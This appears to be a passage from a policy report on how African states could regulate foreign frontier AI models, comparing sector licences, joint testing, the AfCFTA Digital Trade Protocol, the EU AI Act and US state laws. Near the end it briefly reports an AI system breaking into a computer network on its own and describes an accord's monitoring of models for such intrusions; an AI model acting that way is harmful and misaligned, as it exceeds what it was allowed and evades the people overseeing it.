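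The clearest example of pressure over data comes from health aid. ProPublica's *Digital Colonialism* (2026) reports that a new health agreement would require Uganda to give the United States access to the data of millions of Ugandans. A government that needs medicines may accept terms it would reject from a technology company. A similar agreement could include AI rules.

### Has any developer withheld a model from Africa?

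Africans have lost or been refused access to frontier models, though apparently never because a developer objected to an African rule. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under US export controls lasted until July 2026. Egan, a former US government legal adviser, describes the controls as "unprecedented" (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Washington lifted them in stages. By 27 June the government was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of its own new model (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful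 AI models*, 2026).

A second case affected Africa more directly. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, describes a restricted programme for the model most capable of cyber work. The programme admitted American technology companies, allied governments and European standards bodies, but no African government, operator or university. Restricting the model may well have been sensible, since attackers could use it too, but African defenders had to prepare for attacks by such models without being able to test one.

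Developers sometimes respond to regulation by withholding their models. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company willing to do this to the EU could easily do it to Nigeria. But in both 2026 cases, Africans lost access even though their governments had not regulated anything, so avoiding safety rules would not guarantee access.

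### Which levers have the best evidence?

The ranking below is a judgment about how well the evidence supports each lever for controlling the use of a foreign model inside an African country. Most of the evidence comes from social media, cryptocurrency and privacy cases. None of it shows an African regulator making a developer change a frontier model before release.

| Rank | Lever | Best evidence | Main weakness |
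|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sector licences | Nigerian banks had to cut off cryptocurrency traders on the central bank's order | Use moves outside licensed companies |
| 2 | Fines and court orders | Worldcoin deleted its Kenyan iris scans; a tribunal upheld Nigeria's $220 million penalty against Meta | Little force against a company with no local business |
| 3 | Duties on local deployers | Data protection laws already place similar duties on local companies | Hidden use, and companies too small to test a model |
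| 4 | Blocking a service | Italy won privacy changes from OpenAI; Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months | Users get around it, and some models share addresses with other services |
| 5 | Public procurement | Sound in contract law, but no clear African case involving a frontier model | The developer declines to bid or sells through a reseller |
| 6 | Conditions on data centres | Almost none for AI safety | The developer serves the country from abroad |

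## What happens if each African country writes its own rules?

If each African country writes its own AI safety rules, companies will have to repeat many tests, some will stay out of small markets, and regulators will compete for the same few specialists. African start-ups would probably suffer more than OpenAI or Google. Groups of African countries already reduce duplication by reviewing medicine applications together, and they could share much of the work on AI too. The continent's free trade area has a protocol that would oblige states to harmonise their AI rules, but it is not yet in force and would do little to control foreign developers.

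### How differing rules do harm

Most of the harm is still only predicted, because few African countries have binding AI rules. The most obvious harm would be repeated testing. Suppose a Kenyan company sells a chatbot that helps nurses decide which patients to see first. If Ghana, Rwanda and Uganda each demanded a full assessment, the company would pay three times to test whether outsiders can trick the same model into revealing patient files.

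Countries' rules can also conflict. Kenya's AI bill would require companies to keep records of their training datasets for at least five years. If a neighbouring country required companies to delete personal data as soon as training ended, a company operating in both countries could not fully obey both rules if its records contained that data.

A developer may respond by releasing its model late in a small country, or not at all. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so a developer would need 1,250 subscribers for a year to cover a $300,000 assessment, not counting computing costs. Nigeria could easily supply that many, but São Tomé and Príncipe might not.

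Companies can also play governments off against each other. A developer could tell Ghana that Côte d'Ivoire requires less, and promise its new office to whichever country drops more requirements. Meta's threat to shut down its services in Nigeria shows that large companies are willing to bargain this way over privacy rules.

Separate rules would also spread expertise thinly. If ten regulators each hired five people to test models, they would need 50 specialists. If they instead shared a testing team of 15 and each hired one person to interpret the results, they would need 25. Even 25 may be hard to find, because the same few names recur often in African research on AI safety.

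### An illustrative sum

The figures below are invented, but they show how much money is at stake when ten countries regulate the same product.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten full assessments | 10 × $300,000 | $3 million |
| One shared assessment and ten small local supplements | $300,000 + 10 × $30,000 | $600,000 |
| One shared assessment and ten large local supplements | $300,000 + 10 × $150,000 | $1.8 million |

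Sharing an assessment saves 80% of the cost when the local supplements are small. The saving falls to 40% if each supplement costs half as much as a full assessment, and disappears if each costs $270,000. So sharing saves the most on tests that barely depend on local conditions, such as those for cyberattack skills. The cost of separate rules in the first row is probably too high, because a company that has done one assessment can reuse some of the paperwork in the next.

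When the law requires a company to carry out an assessment, the company usually pays for it and may pass the cost on to customers. If a regulator does the testing, taxpayers pay unless the regulator charges a fee.

A bill of $3 million is 0.03% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but three years' revenue for a start-up that earns $1 million. The developer might not have to pay if the law puts the duty on the local company that uses its model. It can also skip a small market, whereas a start-up from Kigali or Lomé has to sell abroad to grow. According to *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent's realities* (Gibson, 2026), more than 5,900 companies in Africa describe themselves as AI specialists. Many of them would face this problem.

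Sharing assessments would not completely solve the problem, because $600,000 is still 60% of the start-up's revenue. Regulators would also need to ask less of low-risk products and let start-ups reuse test results from the developer whose model they build on.

### What data rules show

African data protection laws offer the best evidence so far of what happens when countries' rules differ, because many are already in force and affect AI products. Suppose the Kenyan company's nursing chatbot sends patient records to a frontier model in the United States. In Kenya, the company needs each patient's consent and appropriate safeguards. Rwanda's 2021 law requires companies to store personal data in Rwanda unless the regulator has authorised them to store it abroad. Zambia's 2021 act requires companies to process and store sensitive personal data on servers in Zambia.

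The Zambian rule, read literally, bars the company from using the American model for patient records. The company would have to run an open-weight model on a Zambian server instead. It would then have two products built on different models, and a regulator could learn little about one from the safety results for the other.

Companies have complained about such rules for years. In 2022 Vodacom, a South African phone company, published a paper on data rules in southern Africa with the AU's development agency (ITWeb Africa, *Effective regulation key to unlocking Africa's digital economic growth*). The paper identified three main barriers, according to TechAfrica News (2022): overly strict requirements to keep data in the country, unclear and little-used procedures for deciding whether another country protects data adequately, and legal terms that differ between countries.

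Vodacom, which operates in several African countries, complains that their rules differ. It would save money if it could keep its customers' data in fewer places. The laws of Rwanda and Zambia support the complaint, but they don't show how many companies have stayed out of a market because of such differences. Governments also have reasons for these rules, such as having physical access to the servers.

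### The Digital Trade Protocol

The Protocol on Digital Trade is the closest thing Africa has to a treaty on AI rules. It is part of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), an agreement to reduce trade barriers between African countries. The AU Assembly adopted the protocol on 18 February 2024 and its eight annexes a year later, according to *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* (Chitongo, 2026).

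The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* affirms each state's right to regulate in its own territory, and commits states to develop frameworks for the safe use of emerging technologies. An annex in the collection published by AfCFTA (2025) names AI as one of these technologies. Under this annex, states must:

- adopt or maintain technical standards and regulations so that companies use these technologies safely
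- harmonise those standards and regulations with each other's
- take a risk-based approach, or another relevant one, and check whether existing laws can already deal with a risk
- treat technologies from other member countries no worse than their own
- notify each other of new rules.

A state may depart from the annex to protect public safety, health or essential security, as long as it restricts AI no more than necessary. It cannot bar another member country's company from trading merely because the company uses AI. Ghana could therefore reject the Kenyan nursing chatbot for failing a safety test, but not merely for containing a language model.

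The harmonisation duty is strongly worded, but the annex does not name a common standard, specify any tests or assign anyone to run them. States may write more detailed regulations later.

The annex also covers only technologies used in digital trade by "persons of State Parties", meaning people and companies from one member country that do business in another and have substantial operations in a member country. The Kenyan company qualifies, even if its product relies on an American model. OpenAI does not, though a subsidiary registered in Kenya might if it did enough business there. The states would therefore harmonise their rules on how African companies use AI, but each could still treat a foreign developer differently.

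The rules on data have the same limit. The Protocol restricts requirements to keep data in one country, so it could help the Kenyan company store Zambian patients' records in Nairobi. But the annex on data transfers covers only transfers between member countries. Zambia could ratify everything and still forbid the company from sending the records to the United States.

Two other parts of the package are more relevant to foreign developers. The annex on online safety obliges states to make all companies operating in their territory, including foreign ones, follow online safety laws and publish their safety policies. It also directs states to identify critical infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects, which is the closest the package comes to addressing severe AI risk. Government purchasing falls outside the Protocol, so ministries could still write their own safety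 clauses into contracts, and differences between those clauses would remain.

The Protocol restricts when governments can require companies to store data locally or disclose source code, but the AU's Peace and Security Council supported both requirements in April 2026. The Protocol does let a regulator demand source code for an investigation or to protect public safety. A government could satisfy both the Protocol and the Council by imposing these requirements only on companies from outside the free trade area.

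None of this is in force. The Protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd ratification. In July 2026, a forum in Lagos put faster ratification at the top of its eight calls to action (AfCFTA Secretariat, *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action*, 2026). In September, the free trade area was still seeking the "first ratifications" of its key protocols (Africa Intelligence, *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase*, 2026). In early December, Chitongo found neither an entry-into-force date nor a list of ratifications in the AU's public treaty register.

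Once the Protocol is in force, states have five years to align their laws with it. If the 22nd ratification came at the end of 2027, they would have until January 2033. Slow ratification also delayed the Malabo Convention, but African states can act faster when they want to. The main free trade agreement took effect 14 months after governments signed it in March 2018. Somalia became the 50th country to ratify it in September 2026 (allAfrica's *Somalia Formally Joins AfCFTA to Drive Continental Trade Growth* (2026)).

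### How African countries review medicines together

A company that wants to sell a medicine across Africa has traditionally had to apply to each country's regulator. Many of these regulators have few staff and often review the same documents about the same imported product. In 2009, African institutions and international partners began a programme to harmonise this work. The East African Community launched a regional project in 2012. The next year, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a joint scheme called ZaZiBoNa, which other southern African countries later joined.

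Under ZaZiBoNa, a company sends the same application to every country where it wants to sell. Assessors from one regulator lead the review, and assessors from another check it. The whole group then meets to agree on questions for the company and, eventually, a recommendation. Each national regulator still makes its own decision. The East African project reported that joint reviews cut the time to register a medicine from about 24 months to between 8 and 14 months.

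The results were weaker after the joint review ended. Companies still had to pay fees and follow up in each country, and some regulators took many months to act on a recommendation they had helped write. A shared AI assessment could lose much of its value in the same way unless each country committed to a deadline.

The continental institution took much longer. The AU adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and it entered into force in November 2021. The agency is based in Rwanda and got its first director-general in 2025, 16 years after the harmonisation programme began. It coordinates and supports national regulators but does not replace them. Four countries with a working arrangement produced useful reviews more than a decade before the continental agency had a director-general. This is a good reason for a few countries to start testing AI together before there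 is a treaty.

Medicines are easier to assess jointly than frontier models, though. An approved tablet should have the same ingredients next year, while a developer may change or replace a hosted model before an eight-month review ends. Medicine regulators also agree on methods for many tests, such as checking whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original, but methods for detecting deception in a model are much less settled.

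Regulators also have more control over medicines than over AI models, because customs officers can stop an unregistered shipment but can't stop a model delivered over the internet. Most African medicine regulators had assessors and some laboratory capacity before they began to cooperate, whereas most African countries have no model testers to pool.

Open-weight models suit shared testing better in one respect, because each version's weights are a fixed file. A regulator can check that a hospital is running exactly the file that the shared team tested, and the test result stays relevant until someone fine-tunes the model. The team could start with the few open-weight models that African start-ups use most.

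### Treaty, model law, mutual recognition or joint review?

Governments have several ways to reduce fragmentation, and can combine them.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Gives states common duties that bind them | Takes years to negotiate and ratify, and is hard to amend |
| Model law | Gives parliaments a common text and common definitions | Each parliament can change it |
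| Mutual recognition | Lets a company use one country's result in another | Depends on trust, and companies may choose the most lenient tester |
| Joint review | Pools specialists and produces one set of results | Countries may delay their own decisions afterwards |
| A regional bloc moving first | Needs agreement from fewer governments | Blocs may adopt rules that conflict with each other |

Model laws cost little and are already familiar. The AU adopted one for medical products in 2016, which gave countries a common basis for their own legislation. A model AI law could similarly give countries shared definitions of terms such as "provider" and "high risk", even if their parliaments set different fines, but it would not provide people who can test AI systems.

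Mutual recognition works better for test results than for approvals. Rwanda could accept Kenya's finding that a model answers health questions accurately in Kiswahili, then decide for itself whether Rwandan clinics may use it. Countries should not negotiate recognition pair by pair, because 55 states would need 1,485 separate agreements.

The Digital Trade Protocol's annex on digital identities offers a template for a group scheme. States recognise each other's identity systems if the systems meet set conditions. They may inspect each other's systems and keep a list of trusted ones, and a state that refuses recognition has to explain why. An AI scheme could treat testing bodies the same way. Without inspections, a company could take its model to the country with the easiest tests and use the result throughout the group.

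The Protocol's system of mutual recognition covers electronic signatures, digital identities and similar tools. It does not name AI tests, but its list includes the phrase "among others", so states could argue for adding them.

Regional blocs can move faster than the whole continent. In September 2026, members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal met in Dakar with officials from ECOWAS and the AU's development agency to compare their national laws with regional frameworks on AI, according to allAfrica's *Des parlementaires africains réfléchissent à la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). But the blocs' memberships change and overlap. Burkina Faso left ECOWAS in January 2025, so an ECOWAS act on AI would not bind it. Tanzania belongs to both the East African Community and SADC, and could face two sets of regional rules.

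The most practical first step is for a few countries that already have some expertise to review models jointly and let others choose whether to recognise the results. This needs no treaty, and it would show which tests are worth writing into law. Kenya has the continent's only institute in the international testing network, and Rwanda will host clinics in the programme run by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, so the two have a reason and some means to begin.

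### The case for variety

Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best, so it can be useful for countries to try different ones, as they did with mobile money. In 2007 Kenya's central bank let the phone company Safaricom launch M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, without a banking licence. Nigeria's central bank barred phone companies from running such services themselves. Mobile money spread much faster in Kenya, and in 2018 Nigeria created a licence that phone companies' subsidiaries could obtain.

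Kenya and Nigeria differ in other ways, including Safaricom's unusually strong position in Kenya, so the licensing rules don't explain the whole gap. But if every African country had followed Nigeria's approach in 2007, regulators would have had no Kenyan success to learn from.

A bad common rule also does damage in every country it covers. Kenya's AI bill includes an unworkable duty on hospitals to keep records of training data. If the East African Community had adopted the bill as regional law, that duty would have applied in eight countries, and their governments would have had to agree on a correction, whereas the Kenyan Senate can drop the bill on its own.

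Countries learn little from each other's rules if they measure the results differently. If Ghana counts every wrong answer from a medical chatbot as an incident and Senegal counts only injuries, comparing their totals won't show whose rules made patients safer. Common definitions and a shared format for reporting accidents would help countries learn from their different rules, and would cost companies far less than a single detailed rulebook.

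Different national rules are also harder to defend when the risks from AI are severe. A country can correct a clumsy rule on loan applications after a year, but it cannot undo the harm from an attack that shuts down hospitals. Power lines and payment systems cross borders, so one country's weak rules on AI in its power grid could cause blackouts in neighbouring countries. Countries that share such systems have good reason to agree on a minimum standard for the AI that controls them, even if their other AI rules differ.

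### The Vodacom and Bowmans proposal

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, a paper published by Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans in October 2026, proposes something between a single rulebook and 55 separate ones. According to Gibson, it calls for African countries to agree on common principles, terms and risk classes, and to adapt their rules to local conditions such as poor infrastructure and the variety of languages. The regional economic communities would help make the national systems work together.

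Vodacom and Bowmans also recommend a phased approach. Ayman Essam, Vodacom's chief external affairs officer, said regulation should develop along with technology and institutional capacity. Phasing makes sense where a regulator has no one who can read a safety evaluation, because nobody would check the evaluations it required.

The proposal also suits Vodacom commercially. Common rules would save the company money because it works in several countries, and light rules would save it money because it uses and sells digital services. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*, describes the paper as a pitch for a lighter rulebook than the EU's, made while South Africa was rewriting its withdrawn AI policy. A government can accept Vodacom's argument for common rules without accepting its preference for light ones.

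Delaying stricter rules until institutions are ready has its own risk. Companies that dislike the rules have a reason to argue that institutions are never ready, and finance ministries can save money by keeping them unready. Fixed dates would help. For example, governments could require hospitals and banks to report serious AI accidents from the first year, and require shared safety assessments by a set date in the third.

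*The case against a light-touch AI policy for South Africa*, a University of Cape Town doctoral thesis (van Rooyen, 2026), argues that the country's AI regulation should be enforceable and based on the constitution, instead of relying on voluntary principles. A phased plan could meet much of this objection to voluntary principles if its first phase included at least a few duties that a court can enforce, such as reporting accidents and giving people a human review of serious decisions.

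## Should African states adopt foreign safety rules or write their own?

Africans already get some protection from rules made elsewhere, because a developer that makes its model safer to satisfy regulators in Brussels or California usually offers the same model in Nairobi. But none of the main European and American rules gives an African authority the right to be notified of an incident. African states have good reasons to borrow foreign tests of frontier models' capabilities, but weaker reasons to copy rules on how hospitals, banks and ministries use AI, because those rules work only if local regulators and courts can apply them.

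### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 55* also requires developers of the most capable models, which the act describes as having "systemic risk", to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains.

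The EU AI Act's duties on models took effect a year before the European Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. In July 2026 the EU also postponed its rules on high-risk systems, the part of the act that Kenya's bill most resembles.

| Date | What happens under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those developers |
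| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies its duties to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with about $39,000 under Kenya's AI bill.

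The European Commission can make a developer withdraw or recall a model, though it prefers to begin with technical talks, according to its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Such an order would cover only the EU market, so Kenyans could keep using the model unless the developer withdrew it everywhere.

The EU AI Act addresses harm in Africa only indirectly. It defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market and requires developers to assess such risks "at Union level". A developer that checks whether its model can help make a biological weapon also protects Kenyans, because they use the same model and disease can cross borders. But the act gives the developer little reason to check whether the model will write calls for violence in Amharic if only Ethiopians would suffer. The act covers "affected persons" only if they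 are in the EU, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. It doesn't specify where the incident must happen, so a developer might have to report deaths in Lagos to the AI Office but would have no duty to report them to Nigerian authorities. Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. An African regulator could ask for such an arrangement, but the Commission could still choose not to share a report.

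Africans can at least complain to the EU's AI Office. Its online complaint tool is open to "natural and legal persons", and the European Commission mentions no nationality condition. A start-up in Kigali could also try the Office's channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

Enforcement is only four months old, so nobody knows how well it works. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that an AI system broke into a computer network on its own shortly before the fining power took effect, and that an association of small European technology companies complained of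 Europe's silence afterwards. An African government that relies on Brussels therefore depends on an office that has yet to show how it handles a serious incident.

### American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53 is useful to African officials mainly because developers must publish reports on their models that anyone can read for free. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, before releasing a frontier model, a developer must post a report summarising the model's abilities, supported languages and the results of catastrophic risk assessments.

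Developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The victims don't have to be in California, so an attack in Lomé could count if the damage passed the law's thresholds. But Togo would not necessarily learn of the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says state officials may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Members of the public can submit reports too, according to the statute text at Counsel Stack, so a Togolese hospital could apparently report an incident to California but not read the developer's report on it.

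New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the department. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must also file a statement about who owns them before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act gives individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, so a Kenyan victim could not use it to claim damages.

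The US government also reviews frontier models, but the process is voluntary and confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the framework for these reviews. African governments can hardly rely on the results if they can't read the framework.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

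- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Good audits could make the models safer for everyone who uses them, including Africans. But the auditors will report to company boards, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

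| Rule | Does it cover harm in Africa? | Does an African authority have a right to be told? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Indirectly, through tests of models that Africans also use | No, though the Commission may share information under an agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the damage is large enough | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably, on similar terms | No |
| White House accord | In principle, but no court can enforce it | No |

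### The case for adopting foreign rules

A parliament that adopts an existing law can save years of work. The European Commission set out its first AI strategy in April 2018, and the AI Act entered into force more than six years later. An African country that copied the Act could also use European guidance and court rulings to interpret it.

An African state can copy the text of the EU's AI Act more easily than the institutions that support it. The EU has an AI Office and a scientific panel of 60 experts, while a Kenyan AI Commissioner would start with neither. The copy may also be incomplete or out of date. Kenya's drafters, for example, left out the duties on general-purpose models. A country that had copied the whole act in 2024 would have deadlines for high-risk systems that the EU has since postponed by at least a year.

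Sharing the cost of tests is a better reason to adopt foreign rules. If OpenAI already has to test a model for the EU, testing it again for the same ability in Rwanda adds little. But African regulators would have limited access to the results, because the EU treats what developers submit as confidential and the American federal reviews are secret. They can use what governments and developers publish, such as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 or the reports that California requires, but they cannot verify the rest.

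Supporters of adoption can also point out that the worst dangers, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, are much the same everywhere. This is a strong argument for using the same test, but not necessarily for accepting the same level of risk. The country where a developer is based gets tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a military advantage from a powerful model. Kenya gets access to the model, but would suffer as much as anyone from an engineered disease. A Kenyan government could reasonably want a stricter limit than the US government would, although it has little power to impose one.

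### Consent

African governments had no part in writing the EU's AI Act, though it affects African companies that sell in Europe and African drafters now copy it. The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency made this complaint in a report that iAfrica covered in May 2026. An essay published by LSE describes Africa as largely a receiver of new communication technologies and the international rules that come with them. Enyinnah, who runs operations at an AI company, argues in *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* that the EU's act is partly a tool of European industrial policy, so countries that adopt it also adopt European priorities. Enyinnah wants Africa to help write international standards, not reject them.

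An African parliament can supply the missing consent by debating a foreign text, changing what members dislike and passing the rest. Voters then have as much say over it as over any other law, though the strength of their consent depends on the quality of the debate. This process gives them no say over rules that nobody in Africa adopted but that determine how developers test the models Africans use.

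Rejecting foreign safety rules would not give Africans a say in them. OpenAI would still follow European law, and Kenya would still receive the resulting model. The argument that Africans did not consent to these rules is therefore a more convincing reason to seek a place in future negotiations than to refuse a useful test.

In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) describe the African Union's Continental AI Strategy mainly as preparation for UN talks on a Global Digital Compact. They cite Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, who told ministers in July 2024 that the strategy would be one of two "advocacy instruments" for the African position. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that it can hardly count as an instrument for governing AI, and warn that Africans will have to settle for less than people elsewhere unless real laws and institutions follow.

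### Fit, paper compliance and cost

Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u argue most directly against copying Europe, in an article that allAfrica carried in June 2026. They agree that Africa needs AI laws, but worry that governments keep adding digital laws without enforcing earlier ones. For example, many countries with a data protection law have either no authority to enforce it or an underfunded one.

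Yilma and Mutung'u also worry that Kenya's and Ethiopia's bills both adopt the EU's risk-based approach. They argue that the approach, though not bad in itself, assumes conditions many African countries lack: mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. For example, a right to contest automated decisions does little for a farmer who never learns that the decision to refuse her a loan was automated.

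They want governments to find out, before legislating, how companies and public services use AI, who benefits, who controls the data, who bears the harm when a system is wrong, and whose interests nobody protects. Some of the answers would lead to rules that Europeans had little reason to write. Kenyan workers, for instance, have labelled violent and abusive text to help make ChatGPT safer for its users. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* proposes adding labour protection for data workers to African data laws.

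Enyinnah writes that when foreign rules fit local conditions poorly, companies can complete checklists that satisfy international partners but leave local people unprotected. For example, a lender in Lagos might buy a certificate for a credit model validated in Britain without testing it on Nigerians who are paid in cash.

A good reply to both complaints is that a home-grown law can go unenforced just as easily. Zimbabwe's AI strategy proposes several new bodies of its own, none of which yet operates, according to iAfrica. Yilma and Mutung'u write only that "perhaps" poor fit explains the weak enforcement of data protection. Some copied rules have also worked. Techpoint Africa cites Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation as an example of policy copied from abroad, yet it was one of the two legal bases for the $220 million penalty against Meta. The competition commission had investigators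 and was willing to spend years on the case, which probably mattered more than where the drafters got their wording.

Yilma and Mutung'u think African governments should seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until they have better rules. This would prevent some harm, but it would also harm some patients. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and where specialists are scarce, the alternative to imperfect AI screening may be no screening at all. A narrower moratorium could stop new systems that act without a clinician and let supervised ones continue while someone measures their results.

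Compliance costs are another part of the fit argument. The report covered by iAfrica puts the initial cost of the EU's AI Act at €193,000 to €330,000 for providers of high-risk systems, and at more than €400,000 with annual maintenance. The figures come from a 2021 study by the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies for the European Commission. They are estimates of what a company would pay to set up a quality management system from nothing, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it.

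These figures are therefore a poor guide to what a typical company would pay. Many makers of medical devices already have a quality management system, and the act lets the smallest companies use a simpler one. The study examined the Commission's first draft, three years before the EU passed the final act. The duties on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet check the estimate against actual spending under the law. The estimate also excludes the cost of testing a frontier model. Still, €330,000 would be a third of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns €1 million, so a parliament that copies these duties should find out how many local companies have no quality management system.

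### Writing rules jointly with Europe

Musoni and Mabika want Africa and Europe to write rules together. They made the proposal in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, published by the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM), a think tank that works on relations between the two continents. Their joint framework would combine European experience of regulation with the AU's Continental Strategy and Data Policy Framework, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and ubuntu, an African principle that people exist through their relations with others.

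Musoni and Mabika propose that Africa and the EU support African models and datasets, strengthen data protection authorities and require rights assessments for high-risk tools such as biometric identification. African companies could test their products in supervised trials and show that the products meet European rules, which would help the companies sell in the EU. African governments would then get something in return for aligning their laws with the EU's.

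Africa and Europe would first have to settle some old disputes over data. Musoni and Mabika report that European companies in Africa have put compliance with the EU's data protection law ahead of compliance with local law. Many African governments also want to keep data within their borders, while the EU favours letting it cross borders under strong protections.

The main weakness of the proposal is unequal bargaining power. The EU already has its AI Act and little need to reopen it for partners whose market is much smaller. The AU has no regulator that could enforce a joint rule. The record so far isn't encouraging either. Ministers promised in May 2025 to align the two sides' AI frameworks, but the summit that November produced a declaration that Musoni and Mabika call weak and largely aspirational.

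A smaller agreement might be easier to get, because it would need no change to European law. African regulators could ask for the kind of confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 already allows, so that the AI Office could lawfully warn them about an incident. Officials could negotiate this arrangement in the regular dialogue between African and European data protection authorities that the Lawyers Hub's report proposes.

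### Should the money go to health, power and schools?

A finance minister may object that a country short of nurses should not hire people to test AI models. In 2001, African governments promised to spend 15% of their budgets on health, and most have never done so. Severe AI risk is uncertain, while women die in childbirth every day because they lack care that doctors already know how to give. If foreign governments will test frontier models anyway, a poor country could rely on those tests instead of funding its own.

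The objection is weaker when the cost is small. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten countries shared a team of 15 testers who cost $60,000 each, and spent another $600,000 on computing and travel. The total would be $1.5 million a year, or $150,000 per country. Kenya's share would equal about 0.015% of the roughly $1 billion its national government budgets for health each year, though it would still pay for several doctors.

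Skilled staff are harder to spare. An engineer who can test whether an AI agent might damage a power grid could probably also help run a grid, and a small ministry that spends a year drafting an AI act has less time to work on electricity tariffs. This is a strong argument against creating 54 national safety institutes, and against any African attempt to repeat every test that Britain or the United States has done.

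That argument is much weaker against checking the systems that hospitals and schools already use. Poor countries pay for medicine regulators because bad drugs waste the health budget. The World Health Organization estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medical products in low- and middle-income countries was substandard or fake. A diagnostic model that misses tuberculosis in local patients wastes money in the same way, so testing it is part of running a health service.

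Outside money could reduce the conflict but not remove it. The Lawyers Hub's report proposes a fund of $200 million over five years for AI governance in Africa, or about $730,000 a year for each AU member. If European donors took this money from existing aid, clinics could still lose funding. Governments might also do better to fund the regulators they already have. The same report warns that the credibility of Kenya's proposed AI Commissioner would depend on proper funding from the first day.

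### Censorship and surveillance

Governments can also misuse safety rules. Babalola, in *Harnessing artificial intelligence the African way*, a Nigerian human rights lawyer, fears that some African states will copy repressive laws from their neighbours when they regulate AI. Several governments have already used rules about online harm or public order against their critics:

- In 2018, Tanzania made bloggers register and pay fees of more than $900, as part of rules on harmful online content.
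- In 2020, Ethiopian prosecutors used a new law on hate speech and disinformation to charge a journalist, Yayesew Shimelis, over a report about preparations for Covid-19 deaths.
- In January 2021, Uganda blocked social media and then shut down the internet around its presidential election.

Nigeria's seven-month block on Twitter is a similar case, and a regional court ruled it unlawful.

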